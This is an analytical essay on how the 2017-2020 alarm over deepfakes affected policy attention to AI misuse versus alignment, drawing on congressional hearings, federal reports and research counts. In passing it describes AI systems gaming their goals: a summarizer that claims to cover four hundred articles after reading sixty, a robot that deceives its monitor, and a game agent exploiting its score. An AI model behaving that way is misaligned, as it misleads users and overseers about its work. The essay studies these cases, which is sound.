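# How Early Attention to Deepfakes Shaped the Public and Policy Framing of AI Risk

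## What deepfakes, misuse and alignment are, and what is in dispute

A deepfake is a video, picture, recording or text, made or altered with machine learning, in which a real person seems to say or do something they never said or did. The broader term, synthetic media, covers anything machine learning generates or alters, whether or not it shows a real person. The word "deepfake" comes from the handle of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. By the end of 2020, deepfakes had become the first danger from artificial intelligence to draw wide press coverage, hearings in Congress and legislation.

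Alignment is the separate problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers were working on it well before 2017. The dispute is over how alarm about deepfakes affected the handling of AI risk in general. It may have led governments to focus mostly on malicious people with powerful tools, and so to neglect alignment. Or it may have given them useful practice, or made little difference to anything except deepfakes.

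### How the fakes work

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces the first face-swaps to an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. To swap two faces, a hobbyist trains one encoder on pictures of both people, but a separate decoder for each. Because both people share the encoder, its numbers come to represent what any face can have in common with another, such as the tilt of the head or an open mouth, while each decoder supplies one person's looks. The hobbyist then runs a frame of the first person through the encoder and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. To make a video, the hobbyist repeats this for every frame and pastes the faces back in.

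A generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, also pairs two networks, but trains them against each other. One generates pictures, and the other classifies pictures from a mixture as real or generated. Each trains on the other's results until the classifier does little better than chance. This complicates efforts to detect fakes with software, because a good detector can, in principle, serve as the classifier in training the next generator.

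Fooling people requires none of this. Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, coined the term "cheap fake" (now usually "cheapfake") for deceptive footage made with ordinary techniques: photo editing, lookalikes, real clips in a false context, or recordings sped up or slowed down. The best-known example is the May 2019 video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seems to slur her words. The chairman of the June 2019 House hearing on deepfakes led with that clip, although it was made without machine learning, as The Register's *AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant* pointed out. Some of the alarm about AI was therefore about deceptive video of any kind.

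### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm caused by a person using an AI system for a bad purpose. Misalignment is the system's failure to pursue what its developers and users intend, which can happen without a bad actor. The same system can be both misused and misaligned.

Suppose developers train a program to write text on request, partly by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it toward the ones they rate highly. A propagandist asks it for four hundred letters to local newspapers, each in the voice of a different worried resident and all opposing the same dam. The program writes convincing letters, exactly as he wanted. The harm to the newspapers' readers originates with him.

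Suppose a press officer at the water company uses the same program for an honest purpose. She wants to know what the papers have printed about the dam, so she asks for a report on four hundred articles. The program processes sixty of them and produces a fluent report on all four hundred. During its training, raters saw finished reports, seldom had time to check them against the originals, and gave high marks to the ones that sounded thorough. Training therefore favoured sounding thorough, which usually, but not always, goes along with being thorough. Nobody set out to mislead the press officer, but she now believes something false about her own town, whether or not "deceive" is the right verb for what the program did.

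The usual remedies fit these two cases very differently.

| Remedy | The propagandist | The press officer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of machine-made text | Editors can screen the letters | No use: she knows a machine wrote the report |
| Labels | Warn readers, if he cannot strip them off | No use, for the same reason |
| Penalties | A fine or a prison term may deter him | No culprit to punish, though liability may push the developer to take more care |
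| Testing of the model | Shows how readily it writes such letters and whether its refusals hold | The main remedy: testers compare its reports with articles they have read themselves |
| Limits on training | A blunt tool that weakens honest uses too | Can hold back systems whose work testers are unable to check |

Detection and labels show where a piece of text came from, but the press officer needed to know something else, so a legislature that works only on them does not help her. By contrast, a government that builds up the staff and legal power to test models for misuse could also use them to test for misalignment, though it would need different tests. A tester can find out whether a model will help a propagandist by asking it to. To find out whether the model misreports its own work, the tester needs tasks with known answers and some reason to think the model behaves the same way when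 nobody knows the answer.

The remedies people think of depend on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one cause, one kind of harm and one remedy stand out. In the usual framing of deepfakes, the cause is a malicious forger, the harm is a deceived public, and the remedy is to detect the forgery and remove or label it.

Some evidence suggests that a framing of this kind can last. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276, or 71 percent, dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures. Only one dealt with non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person made or shared without consent) of the kind that classmates and acquaintances make of one another. Yet that imagery, along with scams using cloned voices, accounts for most of the harm Raza found for 2022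 to 2026. Raza argues that this mismatch arose partly because people thought of deepfakes mainly as public-figure video in 2017 to 2019, and early benchmarks, law-review articles, and later press and policy attention reinforced that view. Another reason Raza gives is that researchers can share videos of politicians' faces but cannot share abuse imagery. Raza sorted the papers by keyword and included few from security conferences, where work on the neglected harms may well have appeared. Even if the finding holds, it concerns one deepfake harm drawing attention away from another and does not address alignment.

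### The alarm, 2017 to 2020

- **November 2, 2017:** A Reddit forum for face-swapped pornography opens, by the account of Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department.
- **December 11, 2017:** The first in-depth press article appears on the technology site Motherboard: Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*.
- **Mid-January 2018:** Forum members have built FakeApp, which makes the swaps easy for amateurs, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*.
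- **February 2018:** Reddit, Twitter and other sites ban the videos, a wave of bans covered in VICE's *“Deepfake” videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing*.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a text generator, and holds back the full version for fear of misuse.
- **May 2019:** The altered Pelosi video spreads on Facebook.
- **June 2019:** The House Intelligence Committee holds its first hearing on deepfakes.
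- **October 2019:** California enacts two deepfake statutes, one on elections and one on pornography.
- **December 2019:** The first federal provisions on deepfakes become law inside the annual defense act.
- **December 2020:** A federal act supporting research on detecting such fakes becomes law.
- **December 24, 2020:** MIT Technology Review (2020) publishes a roundup of favourite synthetic media, much of it funny or useful, while noting that apps can now "strip" any woman in a photograph.

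The magazine dated Cole's discovery to 2018, a common mistake. The forum and the first article both date from 2017, so anyone comparing press coverage before and after the alarm has to use that year as the dividing point.

### Official attention to alignment before deepfakes

Deepfakes could have taken attention away from alignment only if alignment was already getting some. It was getting a little, most of it dating from the last months of the Obama administration.

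In 2016 the White House held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for written comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its section on safety and control reproduces a list of problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper from the same year whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop. The running example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. This is a simpler form of the press officer's problem, and the White House published it a year before anyone had heard of deepfakes.

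The Council also judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy." First, it expected General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be at least decades away. Second, it thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, which would build capacity to handle later ones, and to fund some research on long-term risks. The Council did recommend watching for milestones on the way to General AI and reporting them to senior officials, and it cited a survey in which half the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. It put alignment second deliberately, and deepfakes played no part in that decision.

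A companion document went further. NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists "goal misspecification" among the sources of danger in AI systems. The term means that the goals programmers write down may not match the goals they had in mind. Under the heading of long-term safety and "value-alignment" the plan calls for research of several kinds:

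- systems that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value;
- value frameworks that a self-modifying system provably could not alter.

That is a recognisable alignment agenda in a 2016 federal plan, though it is only one paragraph long. The Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015, but that figure covers research of every kind and does not show how much went to alignment.

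In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit devoted to alignment, still called the result "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI was hardly neutral, since it had submitted comments, but its pleasure at such a modest recommendation suggests how little official attention it was used to.

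Congress gave these risks less attention. On November 30, 2016, a Senate subcommittee held what its chairman, Ted Cruz, called the first congressional hearing on AI. His opening remarks, published in the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, focused on growth, privacy and competition from China and Russia. *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), from the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer scientists, reported that the senators were particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. Long-term risk came up through Elon Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon," but according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), the witnesses focused on nearer-term questions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said general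 AI was ten to a hundred years off and preferred to start with questions that could be answered now. Liability for machines' mistakes seemed more pressing, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that America should keep its lead because AI was "available to the bad guys too."

The written testimony has more on alignment than the discussion did. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman asked for early coordination between government and industry on safety, security and ethics, and pointed the senators to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research lab, drew almost exactly the line between misuse and misalignment in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He distinguished costly behaviour caused by malevolent attacks from trouble with actions a system had failed to consider, and from fears that a system might modify its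 own machinery. He added that the values guiding autonomous systems should match those of people and society. He also warned briefly that AI could influence people's beliefs without their noticing. That warning applies equally to propagandists and press officers, and it comes closest in his testimony to the later worry about deepfakes.

The third document of the period came from outside government. In January 2017 researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mentions misuse in the ninth principle, on the responsibility of designers and builders, and covers value alignment in the tenth. The last five concern longer-term issues, including catastrophic risk and systems that improve themselves. None of the 23 mentions fabricated media.

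California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018, well into the alarm over deepfakes, which does not fit a simple story of lost attention. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports unanimous support in the state Senate, and a later California Assembly committee analysis reports more than 60 co-authors in the lower house. However, such an endorsement is easy for a legislature to give and is not binding.

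Two months earlier, in June 2018, two House subcommittees had held a joint hearing on artificial general intelligence. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation." She then turned to her constituents' short-term concerns, which were cybersecurity, privacy, the economy and jobs. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, talked about jobs, biased data and ethics. Neither mentioned fabricated video in an opening statement. Half a year after Cole's article, the concerns that came ahead of alignment at the hearing were much the same as in 2016.

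The claim that officials had taken up alignment and then dropped it for deepfakes is therefore weak. A more defensible version is that official interest in alignment was small but growing, and would have grown faster without deepfakes. That may be true, but it is much harder to test because it depends on a guess about what Congress and the agencies would otherwise have done.

### Three views and what each predicts

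The displacement view is that attention to deepfakes drew governance toward misuse and away from alignment. The preparation view is that work on deepfakes gave institutions tools, people and habits that they later used for other AI risks. In 2016 the Council had hoped that tackling present dangers first would have roughly this effect. The separate-tracks view is that deepfakes and alignment had different causes, audiences and budgets, so neither much affected the other.

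| | Displacement | Preparation | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Bills on AI risk narrow to forgers and platforms, and proposals on alignment stall as deepfake bills advance | Later AI laws borrow definitions, disclosure duties or enforcement powers from deepfake laws | Different sponsors and committees, with little shared text |
| Budgets | Detection grows while alignment shrinks or stands still, at the same funders | Detection programmes widen to cover other AI risks | The two sums move independently and come from different funders |
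| Press coverage | Stories about loss of control become rarer as deepfake stories multiply | Deepfake coverage leads reporters and readers on to other AI risks | Each kind of story follows its own events |
| Later institutions | New AI bodies have mandates and staff for misuse, and little for alignment | New AI bodies employ people and use methods from deepfake work | New AI bodies respond to later events and draw on other people |

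Some of these observations are weaker evidence than they seem. The displacement view predicts many deepfake laws and no alignment laws, but the same pattern would appear if deepfakes were simply easier to legislate on, since they have victims who can testify and culprits a court can punish. Rising coverage of both subjects would fit the preparation view, but it could also mean that AI was becoming bigger news. Evidence about particular people, funding and texts would be more telling. A funder who turned down alignment proposals in 2019 because the money had gone to detection would support the displacement view. An official who learned to test models on deepfakes and later tested them for other dangers would support the preparation view. Both could have happened, in different offices. Support for the separate-tracks view would have to come from a fair search that found few cases of either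 kind. This support would be weaker, since funders seldom record which proposals they would have backed with more money.

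## The view that deepfakes drew attention toward misuse and away from alignment

Nobody seems to have published the whole case that deepfakes displaced alignment between 2017 and 2020. What follows is a reconstruction from authors who each hold part of it. It has four premises:

1. Officials and reporters have limited attention, so a danger that takes up more of it leaves less for others.
2. In 2018 a witness could play a deepfake in a hearing room but could only describe misalignment.
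3. The first framing of a new danger fixes the categories that later research and law inherit.
4. Framing AI risk as misuse puts the fault in a bad actor and the remedy in detection and penalties, which do nothing about a system whose own aims are wrong.

If all four claims are true, deepfakes got officials' attention because they were easier to demonstrate than misalignment, and the resulting laws and research programmes did not help against misalignment.

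Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, comes closest to stating this view in full. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that for a decade people worried about AI have kept finding alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction. One of the examples is ControlAI's own early work, which included a campaign on deepfakes. But that campaign came years after 2020, and Alfour blames the caution of advocates, not the appeal of deepfakes. ControlAI also ran its short early campaigns partly to get funding started and later raised the money to work on extinction full time, so in this case work on deepfakes may have helped pay for work on extinction.

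### Limited attention, and what a witness can show

Attention is limited, but AI risks may not compete with one another for it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp seem to assume that they do, though they want to move attention the other way, from artificial general intelligence to who is accountable for AI's harms. But newspapers don't set aside a fixed amount of space for AI. A deepfake story may displace a story about farm subsidies rather than one about alignment, and a reporter who starts by covering deepfakes may go on to cover other AI risks.

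Congressional committees have a fixed number of hearing days, but the House Intelligence Committee held the 2019 hearing on deepfakes, while the science committee had held the 2018 hearing on artificial general intelligence. Limited attention could have hurt alignment only if the same members, staff or reporters turned from alignment to deepfakes, and neither Alfour nor Raza names anyone who did. Researchers have since run survey experiments on whether worry about one AI risk crowds out worry about another.

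The claim about the hearing room is only partly right, in that deepfakes were easy to demonstrate. In the spring of 2018, BuzzFeed circulated a video in which Barack Obama appeared to warn of the dangers of deepfakes, so viewers saw the danger as they heard the warning. *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), gives the video as an example of the technology's educational uses.

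Misalignment could also be shown, however. In *AI Accidents*, a brief from a policy centre at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding. OpenAI had published footage of the boat in December 2016, so a witness in 2018 could have played it. The footage makes the idea of a wrong goal very clear, but it probably would not have frightened a member of Congress.

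A frightening failure was also caught on film in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian and police released video from the car. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brakes off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash involved neither misuse nor misalignment, since the fault lay in a decision people made under competitive pressure. Advocates of alignment in 2018 had no recording of serious harm from a system that was pursuing the wrong goal.

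### The policy framing of 2018 and 2019

Raza traces the policy side of the framing to Chesney and Citron's article. They posted a draft in July 2018, seven months after Cole's first report on face-swapped pornography, and the California Law Review published the final version in 2019. The article extended the word "deepfake" from celebrity sex videos to every kind of highly realistic digital forgery. It also offered what they called the first comprehensive survey of the harms and possible responses.

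They divide the harms to individuals and organisations into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation includes blackmail, false kidnapping claims backed by video or audio of the supposed victim, and sexual videos made without consent. One of their examples is a man who made a video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. For sabotage, they imagine a rival releasing a compromising fake of a young athlete just as professional teams begin choosing new players, with the fake exposed only after the teams have chosen.

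Eight of the nine categories of harm to society are distorted debate, manipulated elections, distrust of institutions, social division, and damage to public safety, diplomacy, national security and journalism. The ninth is the "liar's dividend", which means that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine video as fake once people know that videos can be faked convincingly. This dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warning people about them also does some harm.

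To illustrate the social harms, Chesney and Citron list eleven scenarios, each involving a deliberate forgery. Eight involve politicians, candidates or other officials, who appear to take bribes, meet spies, or announce a missile strike on Los Angeles. Another two show soldiers murdering civilians and a police officer shooting an unarmed man. Only one involves a private person, a Muslim man who seems to celebrate the Islamic State at a mosque.

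The remedies follow from that.

| Remedy | Whom it acts on | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Forgers, through platforms that screen uploads | Desirable, but reliable tools are not in sight |
| A general ban | Forgers | Undesirable, and probably unconstitutional |
| Civil suits | Forgers | Workable for defamation and emotional distress, if the victim can find the forger |
| Platform liability | Platforms | Congress should protect only platforms that take "reasonable steps" against illegal use |
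| Criminal charges | Forgers | Useful in extreme cases, but little threat to foreign spies |
| Federal regulators | Advertisers, broadcasters, campaigns | A limited role under existing powers |
| Military action, covert action, sanctions | Foreign forgers | Available; the president should declare an emergency that clearly covers political disinformation |
| Constant recording of one's own life, as an alibi | Possible victims | Likely to find buyers, at a heavy cost to privacy |
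| Platforms' own rules | People who post fakes | Perhaps the most important response, with exceptions for satire and a right to appeal |

None of these would require anything of the people who develop the generators, because Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to spread whatever anyone did. They reasoned that governments can slow the spread of a technology when it needs something scarce and tangible, such as plutonium, but deepfakes need only knowledge and data. That was a sensible view of software that a hobbyist could run at home. Applied to all of AI, it would be bad for alignment, because developers are the ones who can find and correct a wrong goal, and because the largest models do depend on a scarce resource, since they need enormous numbers of chips. The displacement view holds only if somebody extended this reasoning from face-swaps to AI in general, and Chesney and Citron did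 not do so in the article.

The best support for the fourth premise comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's February 2019 article on how analysts classify AI risks. Deepfakes are their first example of misuse. They argue that people who think in terms of misuse look only at the last step before the harm, the malicious person, and so propose restricting dangerous technology and punishing culprits. People who think in terms of accidents are just as narrow, in their view, because they look only at the engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for more attention to the pressures on everyone involved, such as those on the engineers at Uber. They also report that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach in the field, so failures without a bad actor were still one of its two main categories more than a year into the alarm over deepfakes.

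Advice on deepfakes did focus on the people who misuse them, though not exclusively. Stanford HAI's *Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) warned that forgers would probably keep their advantage over investigators, and urged policymakers to hold malicious actors accountable. It also proposed incentives for platforms to develop powerful algorithms responsibly, which would apply before any misuse occurred.

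By 2021 there was some sign of the imbalance the displacement view predicts. Arnold and Toner observed that many people were worried about intentional misuse, argued that accidents were urgent too, and called research on AI safety "critical but currently underfunded." But the kinds of misuse they described there were drone swarm attacks and authoritarian governments using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. If concern about misuse was overshadowing concern about accidents, deepfakes were at most one reason among several.

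### How a framing lasted in detection research

Raza's count of detection papers is the best-documented case of an early framing that lasted. Of the 438 papers, 276 deal with video of public figures and one with intimate imagery made by peers. Another 111 deal with synthetic voices, almost all in recordings that researchers can analyse without time pressure. One deals with fakes shared on messaging services, and none with detecting a fake during a live call. The other 49 are surveys, work on watermarks and provenance, and detection methods not aimed at a particular threat.

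Raza began with 13,159 records from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and filtered them by vocabulary, outlet, citations and date, which left 3,124. Raza then kept only papers from major venues and preprints with at least five citations, which left 438. A program searched each title and abstract for keywords worth one to four points each and assigned the paper to the category with the most points. If categories tied, the program chose the one with the fewest papers, which works against Raza's thesis.

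No one checked a sample of the results by hand. Raza replies that the pattern is too lopsided for scattered errors to matter, and the arithmetic supports this. The program had little information for classifying 7.8 percent of the 438 papers, or about 34. Even if all 34 had been wrongly placed in the public-figure group, its share would fall from 71 to about 62 percent. In Raza's own worst case, the share falls to roughly half, which is still well ahead of the other groups.

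The label "public figure" is a bigger problem, because Raza also applies it to work that uses paid actors. Raza sorts 13 widely cited benchmarks (shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring) and puts ten in the public-figure group. Two of the ten show celebrities or other public figures, and three show actors. Raza describes the other five only by the type of face image or forgery. A researcher who trained a detector on actors' faces could have been thinking of politicians, schoolgirls, or no particular group. The count is therefore good evidence that researchers kept working on forged faces, but weaker evidence that they kept worrying about public figures.

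Raza's answer is that the label would hardly matter if detectors built on those faces also protected private victims, but none of the 438 papers trains a detector on one of the face benchmarks and then tests it on intimate imagery, live phone calls or messaging services. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. Detectors lose much of their accuracy even when researchers move them from one face dataset to another.

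Raza uses "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what researchers study and what hurts people, not AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The research neglected other victims of deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, recorded 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

The count leaves out alignment research, but it may still show how a research agenda gets stuck. Raza proposes three mechanisms:

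- **Inherited benchmarks.** A student who tests a new detector on FaceForensics++, a face dataset from 2019, has rivals to compare it with and a measure that reviewers know. A student who wants to detect scam calls has to build a dataset and then defend it. Raza thinks researchers know about the neglected harms, but find the familiar ones easier to publish on.
- **Data ethics.** The bar on sharing abuse imagery is one obstacle. Another is that phone companies and police hold the recordings of scam calls.
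- **Salience.** One fake video of a head of state brings international coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals. Abuse of private people mostly reaches the public as totals in periodic reports.

Of these, only salience could plausibly have hurt alignment research. Benchmarks keep detection researchers working on the same problems, but few of those researchers would otherwise have worked on alignment. The difficulty of sharing data applies to abuse imagery and recordings of victims, not to alignment examples such as footage of a boat in a video game. That difficulty also weakens the case for lock-in, because it would have steered researchers away from intimate imagery however people had first thought about deepfakes. Salience is much the same idea as the premise about the hearing room. Raza also offers the least evidence for it, since the study counts papers, not hearings, news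 stories or funding calls.

### Whether a shock replaces a framing

The most serious objection to the third premise is that framings do get replaced, often after a shock. The American drug law of 1962 began as a senator's campaign against high prices. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects, most of them abroad, and Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to prove their drugs worked and tightened the safety rules. If AI policy follows the same pattern, alignment will get attention as soon as something alarming happens, and the early focus on deepfakes will have done it little harm.

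The history of deepfakes fits poorly with the premise that the first framing of a technology lasts. Cole's article and the websites' bans first framed deepfakes as pornography. By July 2018, Chesney and Citron were treating pornography as the early use of a technology that also threatened elections and national security. The framing that lasted was the one in circulation in 2019 and 2020, when researchers were building the main datasets. It is more believable that a framing lasts once people have built things on it, such as datasets, statutes and careers.

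There is a reasonable reply to the objection when the premise is put that way. By Raza's count, the public-figure group was the largest in every year through 2025, even as image and video generators became much better. It stayed the largest through the 2024 elections, in which Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national result, and through that summer's scandal in South Korea, where fake sexual images affected more than 500 schools.

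Officials held on to the early scenarios too. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) opens with the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, calling deepfakes "a threat to democracy", and remarks that this often-repeated danger always seems to be about to arrive. Wilde (2025) still had to argue, in *Pyrite or Panic?*, for institutional safeguards over digital ones.

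The reply is stronger for research than for politics, and even for research it may be premature. Papers take a year or more to appear, and Raza left 658 records from 2026 out of the count, so work prompted by the South Korean scandal may only now be coming out. Legislators can change the subject faster than researchers because they have no benchmarks to defend. According to Alfour, before ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers, experts warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or superintelligence. By the campaigners' own count, the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. Lawmakers give up little by signing, but this support is still hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes had permanently fixed how they categorize AI risk.

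In politics, then, the displacement view is more plausible if it means that deepfakes delayed attention to alignment. Even a delay could do harm. A government that waited until 2023 to start hiring people to test AI systems for wrong goals would have had to learn quickly, without the several years of practice it could have had before those systems became powerful if it had started in 2019.

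## The view that deepfakes prepared institutions for later AI risks

Supporters of the preparation view think that fake media gave governments and AI companies some early practice. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, made this case to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he said that if "we" could respond to AI-driven fake media, we would be "better positioned to respond to the challenge of other, future AI capabilities." He may have meant OpenAI or society at large by "we", since the same sentence is about the stable policymaking environment that OpenAI wanted from governments. Later that year, according to MIT Technology Review, he argued that the field needed historical examples to learn from before artificial general intelligence arrived.

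Practice with deepfakes could carry over in companies as well as in government. A laboratory that has considered how a forger would use its model can consider how a hacker would use the next one. This practice could help even if deepfakes were not very dangerous. A mild danger that took up a lot of attention would be the worst case on the displacement view, but it could be close to the best on the preparation view, provided that somebody later used what they had learned.

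### The June 2019 hearing

The committee heard four witnesses on June 13, 2019. Besides Clark, they were David Doermann, who until 2018 had run a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for detecting manipulated images and video; Danielle Citron, the law professor who co-wrote *Deep Fakes*; and Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who studied influence campaigns on social media.

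In the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the chairman, Adam Schiff, opens by playing clips. In one, a reporter's cloned voice fools his own mother, and in another, Elizabeth Warren's face appears on the comedian who impersonated her. Schiff turns to the altered Pelosi video only after these clips, and acknowledges that it is a cheapfake. He asks listeners to imagine a candidate on video taking a bribe, a hacker with supposedly stolen audio of two world leaders, and a troll farm using text generators to flood social media with false stories.

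Most of the questions were about who should remove fakes and who should be held responsible for the damage. Schiff and Peter Welch asked about the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Devin Nunes worried that the people who built the filters would be biased against conservatives. Jim Himes asked whether intelligence agencies could still trust their own footage. He also wanted to protect satire, so he was alarmed by Citron's view that platforms should have removed the Pelosi video. Brad Wenstrup suggested extradition and prison terms. Terri Sewell asked what campaigns could do before the 2020 election.

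Two members asked questions that apply to AI beyond deepfakes. Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open source. Doermann said they should, partly because adversaries would get them anyway, though much of his answer was about his own detection programme. Clark did not answer, although OpenAI was then holding back a model. Val Demings asked how the intelligence agencies should forecast the technology's effects. Clark replied that it would be easy to measure how fast the basic techniques were improving because researchers published them openly.

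Measurement was one of five proposals in his opening remarks:

- platforms should share tools for detecting malicious fakes, as companies already share information about cyberattacks;
- the government should consider spending more on detection research;
- it should also measure the technology's progress directly from the scientific literature;
- AI researchers should consider new norms for releasing their work and for talking about it beforehand;
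- the public should get a broad education in AI.

Clark went further in writing, saying that nobody knew how good the generators were or how well existing tools could detect their output, because researchers had no standard way to judge either. He wanted the government to bring together people who could agree on standard measures, and to build "a bench of talent inside government" to assess AI progress in areas that mattered to national security. He wanted this because he thought AI usually advanced faster than policymakers could respond. He also suggested funding studies of how scientists in fields such as gene editing and nuclear materials anticipate misuse.

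Nobody at the hearing mentioned alignment, loss of control or artificial general intelligence. Clark did discuss general AI in his written statement, when he described OpenAI's mission and the research that led it to build its text generator GPT-2, but he did not describe a system pursuing the wrong goal. An intelligence committee holding a hearing on deepfakes had no particular reason to ask about such a system, so the silence is weak evidence that deepfakes had drawn attention away from alignment. It is more of a problem for the preparation view, because Clark argued only in writing that fake media was practice for something larger, and no member took up the argument.

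Doermann's testimony included a better example of work on one danger helping to prepare a government agency for the next. He joined DARPA in late 2013 and started the Media Forensics programme to deal with older kinds of manipulated media. The first paper behind deepfakes appeared after the programme had begun, and his team adapted to it. However, deepfakes resemble older manipulated media much more closely than they resemble misalignment.

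### How researchers on long-term risk took up misuse

Some of the people most worried about AI's long-term dangers were working on misuse before deepfakes existed. In February 2017, nine months before the Reddit forum for face-swaps opened, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the workshop's results and their own further research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

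Eleven of the 26 authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which study threats to humanity's future. Three worked at OpenAI, including Clark and Dario Amodei, whose list of alignment problems had appeared in the White House report of 2016. Others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group; the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank; and Endgame, a security company.

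Fake video is a small part of their subject. They cover automated hacking, attacks by swarms of drones, mass surveillance and targeted propaganda, and treat manipulated video as one form of political deception. They limited themselves to technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and to people or organisations that deliberately set out to undermine someone else's security. That excluded several other dangers:

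- unintended harm, which they left to the existing research on AI safety;
- indirect effects, such as mass unemployment;
- a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers;
- conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast.

Brundage and colleagues called the indirect and competitive dangers "real, important, and urgent", and explained that they had chosen malicious use because it had received less attention. So in February 2018, several people with a strong interest in alignment thought misuse was the neglected subject. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes had already shifted the field's attention toward misuse, though they could have done so later.

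One passage gives the displacement view some support. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers could find a better story about AI than the "robot apocalypse" or the "automation boon", and suggested "dual-use", meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad ends. Although they knew the arguments about loss of control, they were considering a framing in which the danger comes from the user. But they raised this as a question, and the project behind the passage had begun before the alarm over deepfakes.

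Brundage and colleagues' most lasting proposals were about openness. Machine-learning researchers usually published everything, including code. The group asked whether some results should first go through a risk assessment, as they might in biotechnology. They also asked whether companies could let customers use a model over the internet without handing it over, which they called "central access", and whether researchers could share some work only with groups that met security standards. They recommended red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points, and warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

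*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, applied this kind of thinking to fake media in July 2019. Ovadya ran the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence. They cited the Malicious Use report for the general problem, then traced how research could lead to harm, using voice cloning as the example. A swindler must first hear about voice cloning and believe it would help him. He must then be able to use it, which depends on whether he needs an expert or only an app, and on how easily he can fake the number he is calling from. Finally, it must pay well enough for him to continue. Each step is hard to reverse because nobody can take back a tool already in wide use. They called this an "access ratchet".

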